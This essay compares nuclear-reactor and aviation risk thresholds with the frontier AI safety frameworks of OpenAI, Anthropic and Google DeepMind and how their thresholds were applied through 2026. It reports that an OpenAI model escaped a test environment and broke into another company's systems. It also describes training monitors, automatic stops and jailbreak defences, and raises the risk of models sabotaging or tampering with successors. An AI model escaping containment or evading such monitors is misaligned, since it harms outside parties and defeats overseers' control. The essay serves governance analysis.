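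The formula also applies to the decision to keep the 737 MAX flying in December 2018. On the FAA's assumptions, the chance of a crash before the expected fix was about 2%. At that probability, grounding the aircraft made sense only if a crash would be at least 49 times as bad as a needless grounding. If one pilot in ten would have responded wrongly, the chance of a crash was over 20%, and four times as bad was enough to justify grounding. The dispute over pilots' reactions therefore mattered more than any plausible disagreement about how bad a grounding would be.

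Cost-benefit analysis has the clearest logic of these methods, but it needs a believable probability and a dollar value for human life. In 1981 the Atomic Industrial Forum proposed that plants spend up to $100 to prevent each *person-rem*, a unit of radiation dose added up across a population, which it equated to $1 million per life saved. The NRC's 1983 trial policy used $1,000 per person-rem. The final 1986 policy left out the dollar figure. The NRC's advisers had worried that cost-benefit analysis would become the major factor in safety decisions.

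Whoever sets the number must also decide whether one accident that kills 1,000 people is worse than 1,000 accidents that kill one person each. The formula weights them equally unless someone changes it. In 1980, the same advisers had proposed giving large accidents somewhat more weight, with a "risk aversion" coefficient of 1.2. When the number of deaths in each accident is raised to that power, one accident that kills 1,000 people counts as much as about 4,000 accidents that kill one person each.

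### Leaving room for error and delay

For a physical quantity such as pressure, engineers can calculate how much margin a trigger needs. If the quantity rises towards a limit,

highest safe trigger = limit − instrument error − (speed of rise × delay)

In the invented reactor described earlier, the cooling water normally runs at 155 bar and the safety limit is 190. Suppose the sensors can read 3 bar too low, and in a severe fault the pressure climbs by 4 bar per second and keeps climbing for three seconds after the reading reaches the trigger. The highest safe trigger is then 190 − 3 − (4 × 3) = 175 bar.

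The trigger also has a lowest practical setting. If the pressure varies by 5 bar in normal operation and the sensors can read 3 bar too high, any setting below 163 bar will sometimes shut down a reactor that has nothing wrong with it. The plant's actual setting of 165 bar is just above this minimum, which leaves 10 bar in reserve for problems the engineers did not foresee.

If the pressure can instead climb by 10 bar per second, the highest safe trigger falls to 157 bar, below the lowest practical one. No setting can then both protect the reactor and avoid needless shutdowns. The engineers need a faster protection system, a better sensor, or a way to slow the rise, such as a relief valve.

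Margins for estimated risks are much harder to calculate, because nobody can test a core damage frequency against a reference gauge. The NRC left a margin when it rounded 5 in 10,000 down to 1 in 10,000. Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found risk analysis, proposed a much larger one in 1981. He would have capped the acceptable risk from a plant at a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per person per year, about the level of risk people accept in daily life, but told designers to aim for 1 in 100 million to allow for errors in the estimates.

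Cautious assumptions can also build up until they change the policy. In 1986 the NRC proposed that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million years of reactor operation. Its staff spent years trying to define a "large release" and concluded in 1993 that any definition would make this guideline several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives it was supposed to serve. The commissioners let them stop trying to define it. The advisory committee had warned that a working limit should not be so conservative that it amounted to a new policy. Nobody had argued for the stricter policy this guideline would have created or worked out what it would cost.

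### Whose risk, and who decides?

Before making any of these calculations, someone has to decide whose harm to count. The NRC's cancer objective uses the average risk to people within ten miles of a plant. The 1983 draft used 50 miles, which would have made the objective easier to meet by including many people with little exposure in the average. The objective also limits risk per person rather than total deaths, so it is no stricter for a plant near a city than for one in a desert. According to the NRC, the goals do not address plant workers or the environment. Other industries give some groups extra protection. Koessler and colleagues note, for example, that US oil and gas facilities have to meet stricter limits on the risk to schools, hospitals and prisons.

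The people at risk are often not the ones who benefit. Those who live beside a reactor face most of the danger, while the electricity goes to a whole region. The NRC's second goal partly avoids this issue by comparing nuclear power with other ways of producing the same electricity. The NRC's advisers estimated in 1980 that pollution from a coal plant would kill 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours. They proposed that a nuclear plant should cause no more than 10 delayed cancer deaths for the same output, and ideally fewer than two. Frontier AI has no obvious alternative with the same benefits. Koessler and colleagues say that anyone who sets a risk threshold for it must decide how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should count, and what to do when all of these are uncertain.

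In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Khlaaf and Myers West of the AI Now Institute argue that AI companies should not decide how much risk is acceptable. They write that engineers can assess whether a system is safe only after society has settled how much risk it will accept in return for the benefits, and that governments have not yet held that debate about AI. Meanwhile, they say, AI companies and AI safety organisations have set the tolerances themselves, and have used talk of an arms race with China and speculative existential risks to justify weaker standards, especially for military systems. They cite Starr's view that in a democracy a technologist's role ends with measuring the risk, and say that the nuclear thresholds, by contrast, came from democratic deliberation.

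The history of nuclear regulation only partly supports them. The NRC held public workshops and asked for comments, and its advisers described setting the limits as mainly a social and political task. But Congress had left the meaning of "adequate protection" to a technical agency, a panel of experts wrote the first set of numbers, and appointed commissioners made the final choice. Besides measuring risk, Starr proposed actual limits and wanted to rely heavily on the nuclear industry's own financial interest in safety.

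The case for leaving the number to experts is that few voters or legislators can judge what a core damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 means, or notice when new evidence has made it obsolete. Starr argued for relying on the industry because a serious accident destroys an expensive plant, so its owner may want more safety than the public would demand. The NRC would check that owners followed good practice, and would set its own requirements for features that protect the public but not the plant, such as a containment building or a remote site. Starr's argument is much weaker for AI. If someone uses a model to make a biological weapon, the company's computers and software are undamaged, and most of the loss falls on other people.

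Companies know more than anyone else about their own models, and new models arrive faster than governments usually make policy. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies start defining risk thresholds now, although they consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set them eventually. Starting with companies is reasonable if they publish their figures and treat them as provisional. The NRC's advisers similarly offered their 1980 numbers as a focus for discussion, and the agency took another six years to turn the idea into a policy.

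## What do AI companies' own thresholds require?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all rely mainly on capability thresholds in their safety frameworks, without first settling how much risk the public should bear. Their lists of dangerous abilities overlap a good deal, but they differ in what they commit to do when a model reaches a threshold. OpenAI has promised to halt development when a model reaches the worst level on its list. Anthropic made a similar promise in 2023 and withdrew it in February 2026.

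The table paraphrases two thresholds from each company. The Google DeepMind rows come from the third version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in September 2025.

| Company | What the model can do | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ("High") | Give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical weapon | Secure the model, and add safeguards against misuse before release |
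| OpenAI ("Critical") | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems, with no human help | Halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
| Anthropic | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use weapons that could be catastrophic | Keep its protections at least as strong as they are now |
| Anthropic | Replace all its research staff, or double the pace of AI progress | Carry out a list of security, monitoring and testing projects, and publish a report that outsiders review |
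| Google DeepMind | Help attackers with modest resources to cause severe harm with a weapon of mass destruction | Write a safety argument, which a company committee must accept before release |
| Google DeepMind | Do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | The same, and also before large-scale use inside Google |

### OpenAI's two levels

The main list in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI puts an ability on this list only if tests can measure it and it could plausibly kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It puts nuclear weapons on a secondary list, partly because fully studying them requires classified information.

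Each of the three areas has two levels. A model reaches *High* if it makes an existing danger significantly worse, and *Critical* if it creates an unprecedented one. In biology, a model that helps a novice make a known weapon is High. A Critical model could help an expert develop a new threat as dangerous as the worst known agents, or run the laboratory work from start to finish without a human.

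For self-improvement, a model is High if it helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a strong mid-career research engineer would. It is Critical if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time the same progress took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI's example is going from its o1 model to o3 in four weeks.

OpenAI's requirements for a model rated High depend on the risk area. In biology and cybersecurity, OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse before it releases the model. In cybersecurity, it must also have safeguards against misbehavior by the model itself before staff use it on a large scale. For self-improvement, the only listed requirement is tighter security against theft.

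At the Critical level, OpenAI must "halt further development" in all three areas until it has specified safeguards that would be good enough. This is the strongest consequence in any of the three frameworks, but OpenAI had not written those standards when it published the framework. It can therefore end the halt by writing them, and the text doesn't say how strict they must be. An outside critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, made this complaint and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* declared a model Critical for the first time and, in the same announcement, judged its safeguards sufficient for release.

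To decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, OpenAI first runs automated tests, each with an "indicative" score set in advance. Testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses requests and give it the best available tools. They treat the result as a minimum estimate of the model's abilities, since attackers may find ways to get more out of it. A high score triggers a review by the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, which considers the scores alongside other evidence. The committee then uses its judgment to recommend safeguards, ask for deeper tests, or find that the model has not crossed the threshold. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

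Before OpenAI relaxes its safeguards in response to a less careful competitor, it must confirm what the competitor has done, conclude that relaxing them would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and announce the change. Its safeguards must remain more protective than the competitor's, and it must share information to prove this.

### Newer rules for training

In July 2026, one of OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into another company's systems. OpenAI has since added rules for the period before release. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes monitors that read the model's reasoning and actions during training. If they detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes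 that the alarm is false.

This requirement is closer to a reactor limit than anything in the *Preparedness Framework*. It has a deadline, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, which the FAA did not do with the 737 MAX. But it is triggered by something a model has done, and a model could become very dangerous without triggering it.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided a model's life into research, internal use and public release, with a safety review between stages. A Japanese news summary, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes two further controls. If monitors detect that a model in training has reached the internet, the system automatically stops the job. Staff can also order a stop, which cuts off the model's output within 35 seconds.

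The current *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written for legal compliance, confirms that the *Preparedness Framework* remains in use. OpenAI plans to extend the *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

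### Google DeepMind's approval before release

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. They cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people's beliefs, and AI research. Google DeepMind also has exploratory levels for a model that could use its reasoning to evade human control. For each level, it recommends how securely the model should be protected against theft.

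Google's tests have alert thresholds, set low enough to give warning before a model reaches a capability level. An alert leads to a response plan. If the model reaches the level, the company writes a *safety case*, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and cannot release the model until a company committee accepts it. As with the FDA's plans for updating medical AI, the default is to wait for permission. But the FDA fixes a score that the new version must reach, while Google's committee decides for itself whether an argument is good enough.

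### Anthropic's original promise

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023. In a February post about the policy's third version, Anthropic (2026) describes the original principle as "if-then" commitments, under which the company would have to introduce a stricter set of safeguards if a model passed a certain level of ability. It named these sets AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 and ASL-3 had detailed requirements, but Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it did not yet know what models at those levels would need.

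Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protections. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed promises to halt among the features that company policies shared.

Anthropic had been removing fixed numbers from its policy well before 2026. The change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows that the October 2024 version replaced tests specified in advance with a general argument that a model was far enough from the threshold. That version also dropped a sixfold safety buffer, because the company thought the science of testing was too immature to determine how large the margin should be, and extended the maximum time between full assessments from three months of improvements to six. In May 2025, the month Anthropic first applied the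 ASL-3 standard, it narrowed the standard to no longer require protection against model theft by sophisticated insiders.

Each change had a sensible reason. Tests go out of date, and staff who must run them every three months have less time to improve them. But together the changes meant that, by 2025, Anthropic's promise to wait depended heavily on its own judgment of whether a model had crossed the threshold.

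### What replaced the promise

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, separated what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The current version, 3.4, dates from July and has four thresholds: known types of chemical and biological weapons, new types of these weapons, AI systems that could sabotage the company or institution using them, and automated research. It has no separate threshold for cyberattacks.

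For each threshold, Anthropic lists one set of responses for the industry and another for itself. Under the industry measures, a company whose model could help to design new biological weapons should make a strong argument that even well-funded attackers will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. It would probably need security at the second-highest of the five levels defined by RAND, a research organisation. The measures for Anthropic itself are milder. It will apply its existing protections to more uses, identify the most worrying routes to such a weapon, and make recommendations to policymakers. It says the industry measures guide its plans, but that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

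For AI that might carry out sabotage, Anthropic's commitments mainly require disclosure. The company must publish a *Risk Report* every three to six months describing its models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall risk. The report must also state whether Anthropic believes it has crossed its thresholds, whether it meets the industry standard for each, and why it thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. If Anthropic finds that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed publicly, it must publish a new analysis within 30 days.

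The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy approve each report and decide whether to go ahead. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on other companies' models being dangerous anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve it too. Anthropic must also publish a *Frontier Safety Roadmap* with goals for security and other protections. It grades its own progress in public, but the goals are not binding.

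A duty to delay survives in two situations, both of which involve a model that has crossed the automated research threshold:

- Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument. It must then delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

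If five companies were close to automating AI research and only one was not careful, that one would be enough to release Anthropic from both duties. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations, and concedes that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in.

### The argument about acting alone

Anthropic's main reason for the change is a collective-action problem. The danger to the world depends on what all developers do, so one company stopping while others continue may not make anyone safer. That company would fall behind and lose its chance to do safety research on the best models, and "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

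Google DeepMind had taken a similar position a year earlier. In the February 2025 version of its framework, it described some of its measures as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that whether it adopted them might depend on what others did.

Anthropic also cited three practical difficulties. First, its test results had become unclear. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but more powerful models arrived before such studies were complete. Second, governments had moved slowly, which left Anthropic without the international help it had hoped for. Third, some of the strictest protections might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. RAND describes its top security level as "currently not possible" and likely to need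 help from national security agencies.

The collective-action argument is sound, but it supports a smaller change than the one Anthropic made. The old policy already allowed Anthropic to lower its own requirements if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so put the world at serious risk. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. The 2023 version allowed a loosening only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards catastrophe.

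The important difference arises when nobody knows how careful Anthropic's competitors are, which will usually be the case because companies keep their most advanced models secret. Under the escape clause, Anthropic had to keep its safeguards unless it could point to a dangerous rival. Now it has to delay only if it can show that its rivals are far behind or behaving well. Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise before a rival had forced the choice on it.

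A company that cannot build a required safeguard can still keep a promise to wait for it, though the wait may be long enough to ruin the company. This weakens the point about impossible safeguards. Anthropic could have defined the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but it rejected that option as contrary to the spirit of the policy. Withdrawing the promise openly was better than that, because outsiders can at least see what they have lost.

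GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, reached a mixed verdict on similar grounds in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It preferred honesty about constraints to commitments that a company would not follow. It valued the Roadmap and the Risk Reports for their transparency, although both still rely largely on what Anthropic chooses to report about itself. It worried that other companies would use the update as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return. GovAI thought the overall effect would depend on how Anthropic carried out the changes and how its competitors reacted.

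### When is AI research automated?

Anthropic's threshold for automated research matters most because the remaining duties to delay depend on it. It broadly covers AI that can fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as energy, weapons and AI. For now, Anthropic tests for this ability only in AI research, which it considers easier to assess and a likely strength of current models. It will consider the threshold met if it determines that either of two conditions holds.

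The first is that Anthropic's models could fully replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers "at competitive costs", which it defines as within a factor of five. Anthropic does not have to actually replace anyone, but a model that could replace only 95% of these staff would not qualify.

The second condition is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, for reasons that probably relate to automation. It has several parts:

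1. Anthropic observes or expects double the rate of progress in AI's overall capabilities, so a forecast is enough.
2. The new rate must be double two different baselines. One is the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and the other is the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
3. It must be plausible that automation caused a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more computing power or a general rise in productivity.
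4. If the trend continues, it must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

"Double the rate of progress" means two years' worth of progress in one year. The policy illustrates this with a baseline year in which companies use 3 times as much computing power and make their algorithms 3 times as efficient. Together these have the same effect as 9 times as much computing power. A second such year would multiply that by 9 again, so doubling the rate means

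9 × 9 = 81 times in a single year

This threshold is harder to reach than "double" suggests, because AI researchers mostly improve algorithms. If computing power still grows only threefold, algorithms must supply the other factor of 27, which is three ordinary years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3) in one year. Anthropic warns that doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress.

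OpenAI's Critical level is much further away still. Five years of progress in one year, at the same illustrative baseline of ninefold a year, would be a gain of 9⁵, or about 59,000 times. But OpenAI requires that pace for only several months, and its fixed 2024 baseline is easier to work with than Anthropic's estimate of how fast progress would have been without AI.

Anthropic revised this threshold in April 2026 and again in July, and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". The July revision addressed the case in which AI does much of the work but overall progress does not speed up. Suppose that progress without AI slows from a ninefold improvement each year to a threefold one, because the easy discoveries have run out, and AI tools bring it back to ninefold. AI has doubled the rate of progress, since two years of threefold improvement now happen in one (3 × 3 = 9), but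 progress is no faster than in the past. Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed, because the trend could continue at the same speed.

That works for catching runaway self-improvement. It is less reassuring about oversight, because in this example the company would already depend on AI for half its progress, and a model would have many opportunities to tamper with its successors. The separate threshold for sabotage covers that danger, but it mainly requires Anthropic to produce a report.

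The policy also gives no standard way to measure "overall capabilities". METR's time horizons are one possible measure, but their estimated growth rate rose by about a quarter when METR changed its tasks. A true doubling should still be detectable despite an error of that size, but a rise of 70% or 80% could be measured as either more or less than a doubling.

Until 2026, Anthropic's policy also had a lower threshold that served as an earlier warning. In the March 2025 version, it applied to AI that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. The current policy has only the higher threshold, although Anthropic writes that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with milder requirements.

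### How binding are the consequences?

The companies' rules include all four kinds of consequence, from an automatic stop to a public explanation.

| Consequence | Where it applies |
|---|---|
| Automatic stop | No threshold for ability; OpenAI's control on training jobs that reach the internet |
| Action by people | OpenAI's High and Critical levels; Google DeepMind's approval before release; Anthropic's protections against weapons misuse, and its two duties to delay |
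| Compulsory review | OpenAI's test scores; Google DeepMind's alerts; outside review of Anthropic's reports after its automated research threshold |
| Public explanation | Anthropic's threshold for sabotage; OpenAI's right to weaken safeguards after a competitor does |

At all three companies, the strongest duties apply only after people decide that a model has crossed the threshold. A reactor's protection system acts without such a decision, and even the NRC's Action Matrix assigns a plant to most of its columns by counting colours. The AI companies' duties also leave open what counts as success. OpenAI must "sufficiently minimize" a risk, and Google DeepMind must accept its own safety case. An inspector could check whether either company had held the required review, but would have no fixed value to check the result against.

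## What happened when AI models neared or reached those thresholds?

AI companies first had to apply these rules in earnest in 2025, when their models approached the thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks. They added protections without waiting for proof that the models were dangerous. The threshold for automated research has worked less smoothly. Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had met this threshold, after a dispute over whether the company's progress had doubled. The announcement had few visible consequences.

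### Acting on doubt

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic applied its ASL-3 standard to a model for the first time when it released Claude Opus 4. The threshold concerned whether a model could help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic had ruled this out for every earlier model. It could not do so for Claude Opus 4, though it had not established that the model could give such help. In one trial, plans for obtaining a biological weapon scored about two and a half times as high when people wrote them using the model as when they used only the internet.

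Anthropic's May 2025 policy let the company release a model under its ordinary safeguards only if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the threshold. Otherwise, even if tests were inconclusive, the company had to apply the ASL-3 safeguards, as it would for a model that had crossed the threshold. It also had to carry out a further assessment to confirm that the model did not require even stronger safeguards.

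Anthropic could act on the day of release because it had prepared. In October 2024, Anthropic had published a plan for four layers of protection against misuse:

- controls on who may use the model, and for what
- classifiers, which are smaller AI models that check requests and answers as they happen
- slower monitoring, in which a cheap model could pass suspicious conversations to a stronger one
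- procedures for finding and fixing *jailbreaks*, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards

If the alarm was false, the model would refuse some biologists' harmless questions. Missing a real danger could kill many people, so even a small probability of danger justified the protections. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that it had blocked several accounts whose activity could have supported biological weapons development (McPhillips, 2026, *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*). This is some evidence that the monitoring serves a purpose, but we can't tell from it how many other accounts went unnoticed.

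OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can use websites and carry out tasks. It had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice make a weapon, but it treated the system as High in biology and chemistry and released it with the safeguards that rating requires. In February 2026 it did the same in cybersecurity for GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model.

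OpenAI announced its first Critical rating and its approval of the safeguards together in September 2026, so outsiders could not see whether it would keep its promise to halt development.

Google DeepMind's alert thresholds worked much as intended in 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks, and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google did not conclude that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the capability level itself, but it expected a successor might do so within months and sped up its work on protections.

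In 2026, some of the tightest limits on release came from the US government. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the government asked OpenAI to restrict the first version of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners to allow time to assess the model's abilities. OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July. The government had earlier told Anthropic to restrict access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of their cyber abilities. Anthropic's own policy could not have triggered that restriction because it has no separate threshold for cyberattacks.

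### A threshold that became hard to rule out

In early 2026, Anthropic's policy still included the lower threshold for automated research, which covered entry-level work. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to explain in writing how a model with harmful goals might cause damage and what the company had done to prevent this.

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but said that confidently ruling out a crossing was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like. Because of this difficulty, Anthropic had promised when it launched its previous model to write a sabotage risk report for every clearly stronger model, and it now published the one for Opus 4.6. It had therefore done much of what a crossing would have required without declaring one, which was a sensible response to an unclear result.

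Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. It removed the lower threshold, which had provided an earlier warning, when that warning had become hardest to dismiss.

In its first Risk Report under the new policy, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from AI that automates research was very low. In May, METR (2026) reviewed that argument and found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and the absence of any public report of such automation.

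### Just under two

In August, Anthropic had to decide whether its pace of progress had doubled. It reported in its *Risk Report* (2026) that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that went into Anthropic's products, according to the brokerage Webull. Anthropic also lowered its confidence in the assessment because its most concrete tests had begun to *saturate*. A model that already gets nearly every question right can't score much higher, so the test can no longer measure improvement.

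Anthropic expressed less certainty in the private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a central estimate just below a factor of two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low. Anthropic added that it "seems plausible" that the company had exceeded a factor of two overall.

METR, which had access to the private version, published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR calculated that Anthropic's own figures implied a factor of 1.97. METR also thought that the public version understated the acceleration. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR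 and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by July.

The factor was 1.97, so Anthropic's public statement that it was below two was literally true. It was also misleading, because no available measurement could distinguish 1.97 from 2.03. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

The 2025 rule would have produced a different result, because it required Anthropic to show that a model was far from the threshold. Anthropic could not have shown this with an estimate of 1.97. Under the 2026 policy, the threshold counts as met only once Anthropic determines that it is, so the same uncertainty allowed Anthropic to report that it had not met the threshold. The delay probably did little harm in itself, since METR agreed the risk was low.

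Mowshowitz, who writes detailed commentaries on AI companies' safety documents, complains more broadly in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August report conceded several objections but left its conclusions unchanged.

### Measuring the pace of progress

As models near the maximum scores on individual tests, evaluators have turned to combinations of many tests. In September, METR (2026) assessed how well Claude Mythos 5.1 could do AI research, relying mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. METR's second report of 5 November, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), uses a combined score to estimate how fast Anthropic's models are improving.

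The score is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number for each model. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025. It included models that Anthropic had never released, dating each from when most employees could use it. In the main analysis, scores rose 1.9 times as fast in the later period.

That figure depends heavily on how METR analysed the data. The index relies on an assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, and other assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The table combines figures reported by Brinsa and by Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

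| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (plausible range 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from other companies included | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgment of most of METR's team | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them |

The overall judgment also drew on evidence that METR considered more informative than the benchmarks, but Anthropic redacted most of that evidence. The low figure of 1.4 may partly reflect a period of slow progress at Anthropic before late 2025, which would make its later progress look faster by comparison. All the estimates mainly concern tasks with clear answers, so progress on open-ended work could be slower.

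METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. It estimated, much more tentatively, that AI now caused about 80% of it, and that other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher told METR that AI let people try many ideas they would once have skipped because each took a day or two to program. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

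In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster. Cotra explains how this could be consistent with a doubling of the overall pace of progress. If computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast to double that pace.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple model that gives their work and their experiments equal importance,

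pace of discovery = √(research work × computing power for experiments)

With the same computing power, doubling the pace of discovery takes 2² = 4 times as much research work, and tripling it takes 3² = 9 times as much. New ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and Cotra's rough final estimate is 10 times. This is close to the staff's 12, but METR regarded the emoji polls as very loose evidence. Cotra's model is also rough, so the agreement could easily be a coincidence.

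### Had Anthropic crossed it?

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concluded from its report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. The pace had about doubled, AI was probably the main reason, and METR had found no obvious bottleneck to further increases. The lack of an obvious bottleneck matters because the policy requires that the trend seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Cotra also warned that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

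METR's result did not surprise Mowshowitz (2026), who writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's system cards, the documents it publishes about new models, had already given speedups of at least 1.5 and about 1.7. The unreleased models made it much less convincing that progress had jumped once and then continued at its old rate, which was still arguable from the public models alone.

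There is a stricter way to read the policy, however. Anthropic's pace must be double its fastest past rate without significant help from AI, and also double the rate it would expect *now* without such help. Suppose the pace has risen from 1 to 2 and AI caused 80% of the increase. Without AI, the pace would be

1 + 20% × (2 − 1) = 1.2

If the true pace is 2, the pace without AI would be 1.2, and twice that is 2.4, so Anthropic has not crossed the threshold. If the true pace is 3, the pace without AI would be 1.4, and twice that is 2.8, so it has. METR's team would not have been surprised by a pace of 3 or 1.3. Even people who agreed on what the policy meant could therefore have reached either conclusion from the evidence available in early November.

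### Three versions of a prospectus

Anthropic announced its own answer in a prospectus it had filed ahead of selling shares to the public. Zinner compared the three versions.

1. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened.
2. On 2 November, it added that this had already occurred in the past. This version also contained the warning that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
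3. On 10 November, it wrote that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". It removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding it.

Anthropic based the determination on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, the company had written that it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". It also did not think the model was close to being able to replace the company's research staff.

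The two statements are compatible because the system card concerns one model, while under the policy, an expected doubling of the pace across several models also counts. Anthropic explained that much of its evidence comes from "lagging indicators". By the time benchmark scores show faster progress, the research behind it is already finished. A reactor's protection system acts before the pressure reaches the safety limit for much the same reason.

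But outsiders can't check Anthropic's forecast the way engineers can check a pressure sensor. Zinner points out that the prospectus did not state which future models the company had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. Anthropic also kept its forecasts for future models out of METR's public report. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. Brinsa thinks the real problem is that outsiders see little of the evidence and see it late.

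### What Anthropic did next

By early December, there was no public sign that a pause, delay or new safeguard had followed. Anthropic wrote in the prospectus that it was "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold and would report further. On 12 November, Zinner found no separate announcement of the determination in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

Under the policy, meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to a list of projects, and it had begun several of them long before:

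- **Ambitious research on security.** Anthropic had launched these projects by 2 April 2026.
- **"Eyes on everything".** The company must log all critical AI development and use AI to look for threats from both staff and models. By August it was already monitoring some internal use of its models and could block some dangerous actions.
- **Tests of its models' goals and behaviour.** The August Risk Report already included one such assessment.
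- **Better testing of safeguards.** Anthropic's own testers must become better at finding jailbreaks than all the outsiders in its established programmes that pay for discoveries.
- **Risk Reports on this work, with outside review.** METR had already reviewed the August report. At the policy's maximum interval of six months, the next is due by about February 2027.

Starting early was a good decision because security research can take years. It also meant crossing the threshold changed little. The policy sets no deadline for most of these projects, and Anthropic can keep developing models while it works on them.

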